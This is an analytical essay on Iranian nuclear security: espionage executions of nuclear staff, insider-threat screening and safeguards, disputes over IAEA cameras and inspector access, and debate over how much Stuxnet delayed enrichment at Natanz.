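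Bodyguards, drivers and some office staff also have to know where a scientist lives and when he leaves home. Once an enemy is willing to kill employees, a list of their names and addresses may be as dangerous as a drawing of a centrifuge cascade, and far more people can get hold of it. Security staff therefore have to protect more information and suspect more of their colleagues. *Iran executes convicted Mossad agent who was set to flee to UK*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, describes a man Iran executed for giving Israel information about a colleague. It says Israel then killed the colleague, a nuclear scientist, along with more than 20 members of his family.

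The search also reached people who had never worked at a nuclear site. Azad Shojaei carried goods across Iran's border for a living. A court convicted him of transporting equipment that Fakhrizadeh's killers had used, according to *Iran’s Supreme Court upholds death sentence of Kurdish political prisoner Azad Shojaei* (2025), a report by the Norway-based rights group Hengaw. Iran has since executed him.

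### Executions since June 2025

Executions for espionage rose sharply after the twelve-day war began in June 2025. *Omid Behzad and Pourya Safvat Executed for Alleged Espionage for Israel* (2026), by Iran Human Rights, another group based in Norway, counts at least 13 executions for spying for Israel in 2025, only two of them before the war. It counts at least 14 more espionage executions between January and 3 August 2026, including those of two Iraqis accused of spying for an Arab country. That makes at least 25 since the war began.

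In September 2026 Iran hanged Hossein Pedaran. The judiciary said he had given Mossad information about missile sites in Isfahan province, according to Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026). APA's *Person accused of cooperating with Israeli intelligence executed in Iran* (2026) reports the execution of Ali-Sina Mostafavi in October. By November it was hard to separate the hunt for spies from the punishment of protesters. The Times of Israel's *Iran executes 3 men accused of carrying out operations for Israel, US* reports that Iran executed three men that month over armed unrest during the January protests, and that the judiciary described the unrest as operations for Israel and the United States.

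The real total may be higher. Hengaw recorded 85 executions for all crimes in October 2026, and the authorities announced only 10 of them, according to Bianet's *Hengaw* (2026), a Turkish news report on the group's figures. Iran also arrested far more people than it executed. Iran International reports that the head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni-Ejei, said Iran had arrested more than 2,000 people during and after the twelve-day war, but he didn't say how many he suspected of spying.

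President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a new espionage law in October 2025. Tehran Times says it closes loopholes that had let courts try espionage under lesser charges. Iran Human Rights says it greatly extends the death penalty, which is now mandatory for acts such as gathering intelligence or sending information and footage to foreign media. Iran could already execute a nuclear employee for spying. Iran Human Rights' *Babak Shahbazi 10th Israel Espionage Defendant Hanged in 5 Months* (2025) quotes an older law that prescribed "the severest punishment" for any intelligence cooperation with Israel. The new law matters more to people without access to secrets, such as someone who films an air-defence battery from a rooftop.

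Rights groups and Iranian opposition media identify at least three of the executed men as nuclear employees. Iran hanged one of them, Rouzbeh Vadi, on 6 August 2025. Iran International's *Iran hangs nuclear scientist over alleged espionage for Israel’s Mossad* reports that he had a doctorate in reactor engineering and belonged to an AEOI research institute. The judiciary said he had passed on information about a scientist whom Israel killed in June. The New Arab's *Man executed by Iran for spying for Israel was nuclear scientist* quotes his confession on state television, in which he said he had sent Mossad information about Fordow and Natanz.

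A relative gave a different account in The Jerusalem Post's *Executed Iranian nuclear scientist confessed to aiding Israel after torture*. He said the authorities had detained Vadi about a year and a half before the execution, after a dispute at work. If so, Vadi's information about the scientist was about 16 months old when Israel killed the man. Israel could still have used it, since people don't often move house, but that is a long time for targeting information to stay accurate.

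Javad Naeimi was an engineer at Natanz. State media reported his execution in Qom on 18 October 2025 without naming him, and Hengaw (2025) identified him a few days later. According to the official account carried by Iran International, he began cooperating with Israel in October 2023, and the authorities arrested him four months later, after he sent classified information online. Hengaw also dates the arrest to February 2024 but says interrogators tortured him into confessing. If the official account is true, Iranian counter-intelligence caught him quickly but did not prevent the leak.

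### Mehdi Farid

Farid's case is closest to Stuxnet, because the judiciary accused him of trying to sabotage a network from inside. According to Iran Human Rights' *Mehdi Farid, Fourth Man Hanged for Israeli Intelligence Espionage in 2026* (2026), the judiciary said that he ran the management section of the passive-defence committee at a sensitive state organisation that it didn't name. It said that he contacted Mossad online, sent it data on the organisation's structure, security and personnel, and took cash in euros at a secret meeting in Tehran. Mossad then allegedly trained him and gave him hardware and malware, including an infected flash drive, which he allegedly used to try to sabotage the internal network and servers. Salari (2026), in *Iran executes former atomic agency employee amid Mossad spy claims*, adds the allegation that he gave outsiders access by repeatedly connecting equipment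 through USB.

The organisation was probably the AEOI. Mehdi Farid worked there, according to both Iran Human Rights and *Mehdi Farid Executed on Espionage Charges* (2026) by HRANA, a rights group based in the United States. The national Passive Defence Organization denied that he had ever held a post with it, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran hangs former nuclear employee for allegedly spying for Israel* (2026). The denial and the charge could both be true if the committee belonged to his employer rather than to the national body.

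If the charges are true, a USB stick could still threaten a protected network about 13 years after Stuxnet was discovered, and the man who had it was one of the people responsible for preventing such attacks. Someone in that job has good reason to know where the buildings are, how well they are guarded and who works inside. An agent in the security office is therefore as useful as several elsewhere, because ordinary staff rarely need to know all of this.

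Farid first received ten years in prison. The prosecutor objected, and after a new trial in July 2025, a month after the war, a court sentenced him to death. Iran executed him on 22 April 2026. No public evidence explains the harsher sentence, and sources disagree on basic facts, including when he was arrested. Iran Human Rights dates the arrest to 31 May 2023 and HRANA to the preceding winter, whereas Hengaw's *Iran executes former military official on espionage charges* (2026) gives 1 June 2024.

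Salari also reports a rival account from a Hengaw source, in which people linked to Israel asked Farid to act against nuclear scientists. He refused, went voluntarily to the AEOI's security office, and handed over the information and the money he had received. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that a source close to his family told HRANA he had referred the matter to the authorities. These sources had an obvious motive to defend him, and the fact that he had received money casts some doubt on their account. But if they are right, Iran hanged Farid after he did what Zarean had said the AEOI's experts were doing in 2014.

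Ehsan Afrashteh, a cybersecurity specialist, also seems to have trusted the authorities. Iran Human Rights' *Concern Over Fate of Death Row Espionage Defendants* (2025) cites a cellmate who says Afrashteh was living in Turkey when he realised foreign services were exploiting him. His father spoke to Iran's security agencies, and Afrashteh came home in coordination with them. Hengaw's *Iran secretly executes political prisoner Ehsan Afrashteh on espionage charges* (2026) says the agencies had promised him safe conduct. They arrested him, and Iran executed him in May 2026. The indictment accused him of passing on more than 40 secret documents, which he denied.

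Later that month, the judiciary boasted of using deception to bring another suspect, Gholamreza Khani Shakarab, into the country, according to CBS News' *Iran hangs man over alleged spying for Israeli intel agency*. This trick may catch one agent, but it also gives Iranians who want to confess from abroad a reason not to return.

### How much the confessions prove

Courts in these cases rely heavily on confessions, and rights groups say interrogators obtain many of them by torture or threats. Iran Human Rights reports that Afrashteh's interrogators put a whiteboard in front of him and made him repeat prepared statements to a camera for about two hours. They allegedly threatened to blame him for several assassinations if he refused, and an investigator allegedly told him to expect a sentence of two to ten years.

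The trials do little to correct a false confession. According to Iran Human Rights' *Esmail Fekri Hanged for Israel Espionage After 2 Years on Death Row* (2025), Fekri's trial lasted ten minutes and he had no lawyer. The charges included passing on nuclear and missile secrets, although he had no government job. Iran Human Rights' *Bahman Choobi 11th Man Hanged for Israel Espionage in 2025* (2025) reports that the authorities press families to stay silent, often by falsely promising that silence will help the prisoner. Outsiders may therefore hear of a case only when the judiciary announces the execution.

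Even so, some of the charges against the men are probably true. A former head of Mossad has come close to acknowledging that Israel attacked Natanz, and it could hardly have done so without help inside Iran. But unreliable trials are a security problem as well as an injustice, because the real agent can keep working when a court convicts the wrong person.

### Why a good screen flags mostly innocent people

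Even without torture, a search for a few agents in a large workforce will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 10 of a programme's 10,000 employees are foreign agents, and that a screen, perhaps combining interviews and phone records, flags 90 per cent of agents and 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 9 agents and about 500 innocent employees. Although the screen classifies about 95 per cent of staff correctly, fewer than 2 per cent of the people it flags are agents.

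The table shows what happens to those 509 people under two possible next checks. One is a second independent check with the same error rates as the first. The other is an interrogation so harsh that 90 per cent of people confess, whether or not they are guilty.

| Group | Agents | Innocent staff | Share who are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the screen | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
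| Also flagged by a second independent check | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Confess under the harsh interrogation instead | 8 | 450 | 1.8% |

The second check removes most of the innocent people, but three in four of those who remain are innocent. The interrogation adds no information, because it makes innocent people confess as often as guilty ones. It produces about 458 confessions from the 509 suspects, and these look much more convincing than screening results.

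These numbers are invented, and Iran may have had more agents to find. With 100 agents among the 10,000, the same screen would flag 90 of them and 495 innocent people, so about 15 per cent of those flagged would be agents. But real checks are seldom independent. A check for foreign travel will flag a specialist who trained in Vienna, and a second check for foreign acquaintances will probably flag the same person. The most highly trained staff are the most likely to have both.

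### Other ways to limit what an agent can do

A plant can also make it harder for any employee to do serious damage, without having to decide who is loyal. No good public account describes how Iran's nuclear plants vet their staff, divide access or supervise work, so the cases above can only suggest where each measure would have helped.

| Measure | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Keeps some agents from being hired | Someone recruits the employee later |
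| Splitting up access | Limits what one person can reveal or damage | Security staff and administrators still need wide access |
| Two-person rule | Requires two authorised people for a sensitive task | The two conspire, or neither can see the attack |
| Surveillance | Records unusual actions and contacts | Too many alarms, or nobody understands the records |
| Punishment | Deters people who expect to be caught | It doesn't deter unwitting helpers, and it discourages people from reporting themselves |

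The judiciary claims that Naeimi began helping Israel in 2023. If he was already working at Natanz by then, vetting at hiring would have missed him. Repeating the checks every few years would help, but each round would flag more innocent employees.

A two-person rule can protect very well against deliberate sabotage. In the example with 10 agents among 10,000 staff, the chance that two people picked at random are both agents is about one in 1.1 million. The plant has to choose the pairs, though, because two agents who can choose their own shifts will work together. The rule would have stopped Stuxnet only if the second engineer had checked the program on a clean computer instead of just watching the first engineer load it.

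Monitoring staff for specific actions works better than trying to measure their loyalty. If Farid did repeatedly connect equipment through USB, a log of new devices could have exposed him without anyone reading his private messages. Blocking the ports would have been better still. It would also have stopped an honest contractor who didn't know his USB stick was infected, and whom the death penalty therefore couldn't deter.

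Harsh punishment can keep people who know something is wrong from saying so. An employee might answer a few friendly messages online and then realise that they came from Mossad. If the employee sees a 10 per cent chance that security officers will find out by themselves, and a 20 per cent chance that they will treat a voluntary report as a confession, staying silent is safer. A heavier penalty doesn't change this, because the employee would face the same penalty either way. The state would have to make reporting safer, for instance by promising in advance not to prosecute anyone for contacts they disclose promptly, and then keeping that promise.

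### What suspicion costs a plant

If the programme in the example suspended everyone the screen flagged, it would lose 5 per cent of its workforce to remove nine agents. Iran has actually lost far fewer people, but some were hard to replace. Vadi, whom Iran executed in the summer of 2025, had written a 2011 paper with senior nuclear experts whom Israel killed in the June war that year. In May 2026 Iran hanged Erfan Shakourzadeh, whom Iran Human Rights' *Student Erfan Shakourzadeh Executed for Espionage Charges* (2026) describes as an elite master's student at a leading technical university. Iran International also reports that a nuclear scientist who used to work for the IAEA received a ten-year sentence on a charge of spying for Britain. Young engineers who hear of such cases may prefer a career elsewhere, though nobody has measured how many do.

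Fear of blame can also lead staff to hide the faults that would reveal sabotage. At the IR-1's normal failure rate, as many as 11 centrifuges a week would have failed at Natanz in late 2009 without any sabotage. If each failure starts a search for a culprit, operators will learn to report fewer failures or to record them as something harmless. Stuxnet's makers wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns, and staff who cover up breakdowns would help them hide it. The plant would then lack the records needed to notice that one module is breaking down several times as often as the others.

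No public evidence shows how often this happens at Iranian plants, but the relative's claim that Vadi's arrest followed a dispute at work suggests how it could. If a quarrel at work can lead to an espionage charge, an engineer who thinks a colleague has made a mistake may not mention it. A plant can reduce that risk by sending fault reports to a maintenance team with no power to punish, and calling in security officers only after engineers find signs of tampering.

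## Restrictions on international inspectors and their cameras

Iran could not screen foreign inspectors the way it screened its own staff. IAEA inspectors have legal immunity and leave behind cameras that Iran may not open. In 2021, a year when its centrifuge programme was attacked twice, Iran began searching the inspectors and later asked whether saboteurs had used the agency's cameras.

### What the inspectors' equipment records

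The IAEA's cameras photograph rooms where workers make, store or move sensitive items. Its seals go on containers, machines and memory cards. Nobody can break a seal without leaving a mark, though a seal doesn't keep anyone out. At Natanz, an enrichment monitor on the pipework measured the share of the uranium in the gas that was uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. A flow meter at Iran's heavy-water plant recorded the plant's output.

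The IAEA uses this equipment to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to material or machines. Suppose a workshop makes 600 centrifuge rotor tubes in six months, but Iran declares only 430 and shows inspectors only those. Camera footage would reveal the other 170. Without it, the inspectors' count would match the declaration, and they would have no sign that more tubes existed.

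Two agreements governed the equipment. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, is binding and mainly covers nuclear material. The 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief, added monitoring of centrifuge workshops, uranium ore concentrate and heavy water. In June 2022, about 40 cameras operated under the safeguards agreement and 27 under the deal, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

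Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, showed reporters one of the cameras in December 2021. It was a standard model, and the agency uses between 1,000 and 2,000 of them around the world. Grossi said that "cyberattack is not possible." The Jerusalem Post reports that the camera stores data internally, is not connected to a network and shows traces of any tampering.

A security officer might still worry about an IAEA camera because it is a foreign electronic device that spends months in a secret room. The sealed housing lets the IAEA trust the pictures, but it also stops the host from checking what else is inside. The pictures show where the machines stand and how fast people work, and they normally go to the IAEA. Iran had already claimed to have found explosives and altered parts in imported equipment, so it had some reason to suspect the cameras.

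### Searches and sealed recordings

In April 2021, the month of the explosion at Natanz, guards at Iran's nuclear facilities began subjecting IAEA inspectors to invasive physical searches. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes the searches as "excessively invasive" and reports that inspectors felt intimidated. The IAEA complained in June, August and October. In November Iran replied that inspectors should comply and that the IAEA should report any specific misconduct. The IAEA answered that several of the new procedures violated its inspectors' immunity and that some did not match accepted security practice at nuclear facilities elsewhere.

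By then Iran had also stopped giving the IAEA the recordings that the 2015 deal provided for. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and a new Iranian law required the government to end the extra monitoring on 23 February 2021. Two days before the deadline, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the equipment would keep running for up to three months but the recordings would stay in Iran. According to *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022), Iran would hand them over once the deal was restored.

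This arrangement could satisfy both sides. Iran's enemies could not get the footage from the IAEA, because the IAEA didn't have it, and the inspectors could use it to fill in the missing months later. But seals can't stop a government from destroying recordings in its own country. They would only show inspectors that someone had opened the box, not what had been on the cards.

The arrangement also kept expiring. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), a quarterly report dated 7 September, describes a one-month extension to 24 June, after which Iran did not officially say what would happen next. The IAEA had only informal indications that its cameras were still recording. Equipment that doesn't regularly send data to Vienna needs servicing every three months, and that period ended around 24 August without a visit.

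On 12 September Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the new head of the AEOI, agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the memory cards. Both organisations would seal the used cards, so neither could open them without the other noticing. The agreement broke down within two weeks in a dispute over one workshop.

### The attack on the Karaj workshop

The workshop was at the TESA complex in Karaj, a city near Tehran. It made rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints used in some centrifuge rotors. The IAEA monitored it with four cameras. On 23 June 2021, apparent sabotage damaged the site. Iran blamed Israel and told the IAEA that it had removed the cameras.

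The IAEA asked to check the cameras on 9 July and again on 12 August. Its inspectors saw them on 4 September and found one destroyed, one severely damaged and two apparently intact. They put the memory cards from three of the cameras under seal. The destroyed camera's memory card and recording unit were missing, and according to the IAEA's November report, the remains included no fragments of either. The AEOI later said the sabotage had destroyed the records, but Grossi called the disappearance "very strange".

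From 20 to 22 September, Iran let inspectors service their equipment everywhere except Karaj. The IAEA reported that Iran kept inspectors out of the Karaj workshop on 26 September, when they arrived at the complex to install new cameras or confirm that production had not resumed. The next day, Iran said the agreement had never covered Karaj. Grossi replied that the agreement excluded no location. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports two more failed attempts in October.

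In a communication dated 28 October, Iran said it was investigating whether "terrorists" had attacked the complex with the help of the cameras. It asked the IAEA to waive the cameras' immunity so that investigators could examine them. Grossi refused the waiver and rejected the suspicion, saying that the cameras were commercially available and that the IAEA verified each one on delivery and tracked it afterward. But he offered to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present.

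Inspecting a camera on delivery can fail to reveal that it has been altered, just as Iran's own laboratories could miss an altered pump. Grossi later claimed that nobody could tamper with the cameras, but an engineer could not guarantee that.

Iran's suspicion was even weaker, though. An offline camera could have helped the attackers only if it contained a hidden transmitter or similar device, or if they had obtained its recordings. The recordings had stayed in Iran since February, and Iran had kept the cameras for more than ten weeks before showing them to the inspectors, which gave it time to look for a transmitter.

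### What the joint examination could establish

The dispute ended on 15 December 2021 with a version of Grossi's offer. The IAEA agreed to give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information on 19 December, to analyse in front of IAEA inspectors. It would then reinstall cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. IAEA (2022) confirms that both steps took place.

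Investigators could compare a sample camera with the cameras from Karaj to look for additions. The sample alone could not clear the Karaj cameras, since a saboteur might have altered only those. ISNA's *Iran voluntarily allows IAEA to replace its damaged cameras with new ones* (2021), an Iranian news report, attributes Iran's decision to allow new cameras partly to the completion of checks on the affected ones, but mentions no evidence of tampering. Gambrell (2021), in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*, writes that Iran had made the allegation without evidence. In 2014 Iran had shown foreign reporters supposedly sabotaged pumps and modems. It would have had good reason to show them an altered IAEA camera too, so it probably didn't find one.

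The examination settled the argument about the device, but too late to fill the gap in the monitoring record. Masterson cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had restarted the workshop in August and had since made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. The new cameras arrived at the end of December, and the IAEA still could not see what they recorded. In January Iran said it would move production to Isfahan. On 22 January inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and removed the cameras after about three weeks there. Two days later they installed cameras at the new workshop.

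### What the IAEA could no longer reconstruct

Iran had much more equipment removed in June 2022, after the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution criticising the country. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the Iranian foreign ministry called the resolution hasty and said it was based on fake information from Israel. On 8 June Iran told the IAEA that the cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and the heavy-water flow meter would be removed if its safeguards agreement did not require them. Inspectors began taking the cameras down the next day and sealed them in storage with their data.

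The record of Iran's rotor tube and bellows production since February 2021 already had a gap, because a recording was lost and Karaj went unmonitored for months. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) explains that the agency had still hoped to check Iran's declarations against the remaining footage. After Iran turned off the cameras, the agency could no longer expect to be fully confident that Iran would declare all the centrifuges, ore concentrate and heavy water it had made since February 2021.

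According to the report, Iran had three to four weeks to let the equipment back in. After that, the IAEA would need significantly stricter inspections to confirm Iran's declarations. In The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, Grossi warns that without the cameras, Iran could make centrifuges and send them to unknown locations. It is much harder to find a few hundred centrifuges in a country the size of Iran than to film them leaving a workshop.

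### How inspectors' findings reach Iran's enemies

Iran gave no public evidence for its charge about the Karaj cameras. Its 2022 complaint was that Israel had given the IAEA false information, which, even if true, doesn't show that inspectors passed anything to Israel.

A better argument for Iran's worry, which does not depend on spying, is that the United States receives the IAEA's reports on Iran because the agency sends them to its Board of Governors and the UN Security Council. The Board often releases them to the public soon afterwards. The November 2021 report, which was public by 25 November, describes an inspection of the Arak reactor on 10 November. Workers were installing the control room and its control cabinets, and had finished initial tests of the secondary cooling system.

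The report is useful to a saboteur because it disclosed when control equipment was being installed at the reactor, where Iran had said in 2014 that someone had tampered with pumps for the second circuit. It didn't disclose who supplied the equipment or how Iran guarded it, which an attacker would also need to know. The IAEA's defence of its cameras still doesn't address this concern, since the agency published the information itself. It could publish less detail or publish it later, but other governments and independent analysts would then have less information to check its conclusions against.

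### Access after the war of June 2025

In 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Inspections that had been routine under the safeguards agreement became political decisions. The government had to coordinate its decision on each inspection request with the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted that November in *Grossi*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA.

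An agreement reached in Cairo was supposed to restore cooperation under the new conditions. Inspectors returned to several undamaged sites, including the Tehran research reactor, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. In 2026 a second war brought more strikes. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by November 2026 the inspectors' only recent visit had been to the Bushehr power plant in September. That same month, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

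Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. According to Grossi, the IAEA had by then lacked continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium at the affected sites for about 18 months.

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. It doesn't know where this material is now. Libnanews' *Iran: IAEA calls for return of inspections* (2026) adds that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit.

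### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors check what they need to while the host shields anything else that is sensitive. The host might cover control screens, keep inspectors on a marked route or let them see only part of a room. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider inspection rights, expressly allows such arrangements to protect secrets and physical security. Iran stopped applying the protocol, the agreement best suited to this problem, in February 2021, just before the attacks on Natanz and Karaj.

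After the April 2021 explosion at Natanz, Iran kept IAEA inspectors out of the area between the centrifuge cascades, citing safety and security. Iran and the IAEA then agreed on a temporary alternative way to check the cascades. The IAEA's public reports don't describe the method, but it evidently gave useful results, since the agency could still report in November that 31 cascades of IR-1 centrifuges were in place at the plant and that 28 of them were receiving gas.

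Natanz was an easy case for managed access because the inspectors mostly needed to know how many cascades there were and what they were doing. A workshop is harder, because one concealed corner could hold undeclared tubes. At Karaj, cameras that showed only the exits and the finished parts might have revealed less, but the inspectors would have had to be sure that there was no other way out. Neither side is known to have proposed this.

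After June 2025, keeping screens out of inspectors' view would not have been enough, because Iran also had reason to hide where its surviving equipment was. Inspectors could hardly visit a secret site without learning its location.

### Fear, bargaining or concealment

The searches are the best evidence that Iran really feared espionage. They began in the same month as the Natanz explosion and brought Iran no obvious benefit in negotiations, although a government with something to hide could also gain from intimidating inspectors. The camera dispute is weaker evidence of fear. In September 2021 Iran let inspectors service IAEA cameras everywhere except Karaj, where it said the cameras were under suspicion. If its investigators distrusted the standard model, they should have wanted all the cameras switched off, and if they distrusted only the four from Karaj, they had little reason to refuse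 new ones.

Bargaining explains most of what Iran did in 2021 and 2022. The Independent quotes Eslami as saying that other countries had broken their commitments, so there was "no necessity for the cameras' existence". Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, reports that Iran's envoy to the IAEA said the agency would get the memory cards when the 2015 deal resumed. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras it had accepted under the deal but kept about 40 others, even though a hidden transmitter would be just as dangerous in the ones it kept. Fear of the cameras may also have played a part, since a government can worry about a risk and still accept it if it gets enough in return.

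The evidence of concealment is mixed. The missing recording unit and the months of unwatched production at Karaj are suspicious, and Israel Hayom (2022) reports that diplomats were concerned Iran might have secretly removed equipment. But some of Karaj's output seems to have gone to a declared plant. In November 2021 inspectors counted 166 advanced centrifuges in a cascade at Fordow, close to the number of machines for which Karaj had reportedly made parts. Grossi thought it "a logical conclusion" that they came from Karaj. If he was right, Iran had not hidden most of the known production, though inspectors can't know how much more Karaj produced.

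After June 2025, Iran had much better grounds for fearing that an enemy would bomb whatever inspectors found, and it also had more to gain from hiding its uranium. The IAEA can't account for the material, but that doesn't prove that Iran has diverted it to a weapons programme. Some findings would help to distinguish between the three explanations.

| Finding | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
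| A neutral laboratory finds an added transmitter in a camera from Karaj | Fear of espionage |
| Iran releases the sealed recordings, complete, soon after sanctions relief | Bargaining |
| Recordings are missing for the months when production was highest | Concealment |
| Iran accepts checks that don't reveal the location of its sites, without asking for sanctions relief | Fear of espionage |
| Inspectors find centrifuges or uranium that Iran left out of its declarations | Concealment |

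Iran could provide some of this evidence without opening a secret site. It could take its uranium containers to a place it chose, where inspectors would weigh them, measure the enrichment and attach seals. Satellites might follow the trucks and reveal new targets, and some containers may lie under rubble, so a refusal would not prove that Iran was hiding a weapons programme. But Iran could start with a single container from a site its enemies already know about. If it refused even that while demanding sanctions relief, fear of revealing new targets would not explain the refusal.

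## How far the measures protected Iran's facilities

Iran's precautions did not keep Natanz, its main enrichment plant, safe. Saboteurs set off explosions there in 2020 and 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. The precautions may still have prevented other attacks, though checks on software and spare parts could not have stopped the bombing.

### What would count as success

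Protection can reduce the number of intrusions, limit the damage from each one, speed up recovery or force attackers to spend more. A plant can improve on one of these while getting worse on another. Suppose a plant suffers four intrusions a year, each of which wrecks 250 centrifuges. After it adds guards and checks, it suffers one a year, which wrecks 1,000. Intrusions have fallen by three-quarters, but the plant still loses 1,000 centrifuges a year.

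Outsiders can most easily see serious damage and how quickly Iran repairs it, using satellite pictures and IAEA counts. They learn of an intrusion only if someone finds it and discloses it, and Stuxnet circulated for more than two and a half years before anyone outside the operation is known to have identified it. The resources an attacker used are hardest to learn about, because governments rarely admit to covert operations that failed.

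Enrichment figures are the best numbers available, but they can't show whether the measures worked. Output can rise after an attack because the plant switched on idle machines, and it can fall because the government accepted a limit in negotiations. Years of growth may mean that the protection is good or that nobody is attacking.

### Centrifuges and enriched uranium, 2009–2013

The table covers the main plant at Natanz. Albright and colleagues compiled the 2009 counts from inspectors' reports. The January 2010 count comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), and the August and November 2010 counts come from two later IAEA reports (both 2010). The last row comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013). The two approximate totals are calculated from the number of cascades.

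| Date | Centrifuges installed | Cascades enriching |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | about 8,300 | 28 |
| Early November 2009 | 8,692 | 24 |
| Late January 2010 | 8,610 | 23 |
| August 2010 | 8,856 | 23 |
| Early November 2010 | about 8,900 | 29 |
| November 2013 | 16,428 | 52 |

More than half the installed centrifuges were not enriching even before the worst of the breakage, so Iran could lose about 1,000 machines and maintain its output, especially if it prioritized repairs to the cascades that were running.

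Reported output rose in the months when the centrifuges were failing. NPEC, an American non-proliferation research group, calculates that the plant made a steady 57 kilograms of enriched uranium a month for most of 2009, then 78 kilograms a month from 23 November 2009 to 29 January 2010. But the higher rate relies on Iran's own estimate that it had made 257 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride in that period. The IAEA used readings from weighing equipment to confirm that 159 kilograms had come out of the process.

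The other 98 kilograms may have been in the plant's cold traps, chilled vessels that collect the gas. The IAEA calculated that 259 kilograms of gas of all kinds was still inside the plant, mostly in these traps, and found nothing suspicious about that. But if we count only what came out, the rate fell to about 48 kilograms of uranium a month. The true rate was probably between 48 and 78 kilograms, so we can't tell from these figures whether output rose or fell during the worst weeks.

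The later growth is much clearer. Between the end of January 2010 and early November 2013 the plant produced about 8,290 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. That is about 124 kilograms of uranium a month, more than twice the rate for most of 2009. By then Iran had also installed 2,710 centrifuges at Fordow and produced 410 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 20 per cent.

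### The dispute over delay

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran range from no time at all to five years or more. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, made the best-known case that it caused no delay. Her paper *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she reasoned that the plant's performance improved every year, including the period when the worm was supposedly damaging it. The magazine contrasts this with a suggestion from Kaspersky that the attack might have set Iran back five years or more.

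The political scientist Jon Lindsay takes a position between these, accepting at most "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate", as quoted by the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The Institute for Science and International Security also took a middle view, but called Stuxnet's effect "significant" in February 2011, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

The two sides mostly disagree about what to compare the output figures with. Barzashka compares them with earlier output and finds no fall, while Albright and his co-authors compare them with what the machines should have produced and find a shortfall. Barzashka concedes that output might have grown faster without the attack, so the two positions are closer than they look.

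Iran had 28 cascades enriching uranium in August 2009 and 29 in November 2010, so by this rough measure it took about 15 months to get back to where it had started. If Stuxnet caused all of that, it delayed the expansion by more than a year. But poor manufacturing or a decision to hold back could account for part of the delay. The IAEA gave no reason for the disconnected machines, and the Institute for Science and International Security pointed out at the time that Iran had no duty to explain them. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, said in January 2011 that the programme had slowed down, and she credited sanctions.

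Analysts also disagreed about how well the surviving machines worked. Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010* describes a study which found that Iran's centrifuges were performing 60 per cent better than a year earlier. Albright and colleagues noticed that during 2010 Iran was using more gas for each kilogram of product, which could mean that the machines were enriching poorly. They were comparing 2010 with the three months before February, though, and Iran's unconfirmed estimate of 257 kilograms makes those three months look unusually efficient. Over longer periods the change disappears. Iran used 11.7 kilograms of gas for each kilogram of product up to November 2009, and 11.4 kilograms in the four years after that. (This is a crude measure, because it ignores small differences in how far Iran enriched the gas.)

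In November 2010, Iran temporarily stopped enrichment at Natanz after widespread fluctuations in the centrifuges, and didn't say why. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious. Stuxnet might have caused the fluctuations, or Iran might have shut the plant down to clean its computers. A clean-up would have been sensible, though late, because the worm had been public knowledge for five months.

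The institute had another reason to think that a modest loss could hurt Iran. According to Iran Times, it estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in all. But by November 2013 Iran had 18,130 installed at Fordow and the main Natanz plant, not counting broken ones. Either Iran had more material than the institute thought, or it obtained more despite the sanctions.

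The 2015 nuclear deal reduced Iran's centrifuge count far more than Stuxnet did. It limited the main plant to 5,060 working IR-1s, about 10,000 fewer than were installed there in 2013. That drop was about ten times the one Stuxnet caused, and it had nothing to do with sabotage, so the centrifuge count alone doesn't show how secure Iran's facilities were.

Barzashka also argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran, because it made the Iranians more careful about protecting their plants and led the world to believe the programme had suffered a major setback, which let Iran make progress quietly. The growth from 2010 to 2013 could reflect either better protection or an end to the attacks, so the later breaches are a better test of whether the measures worked.

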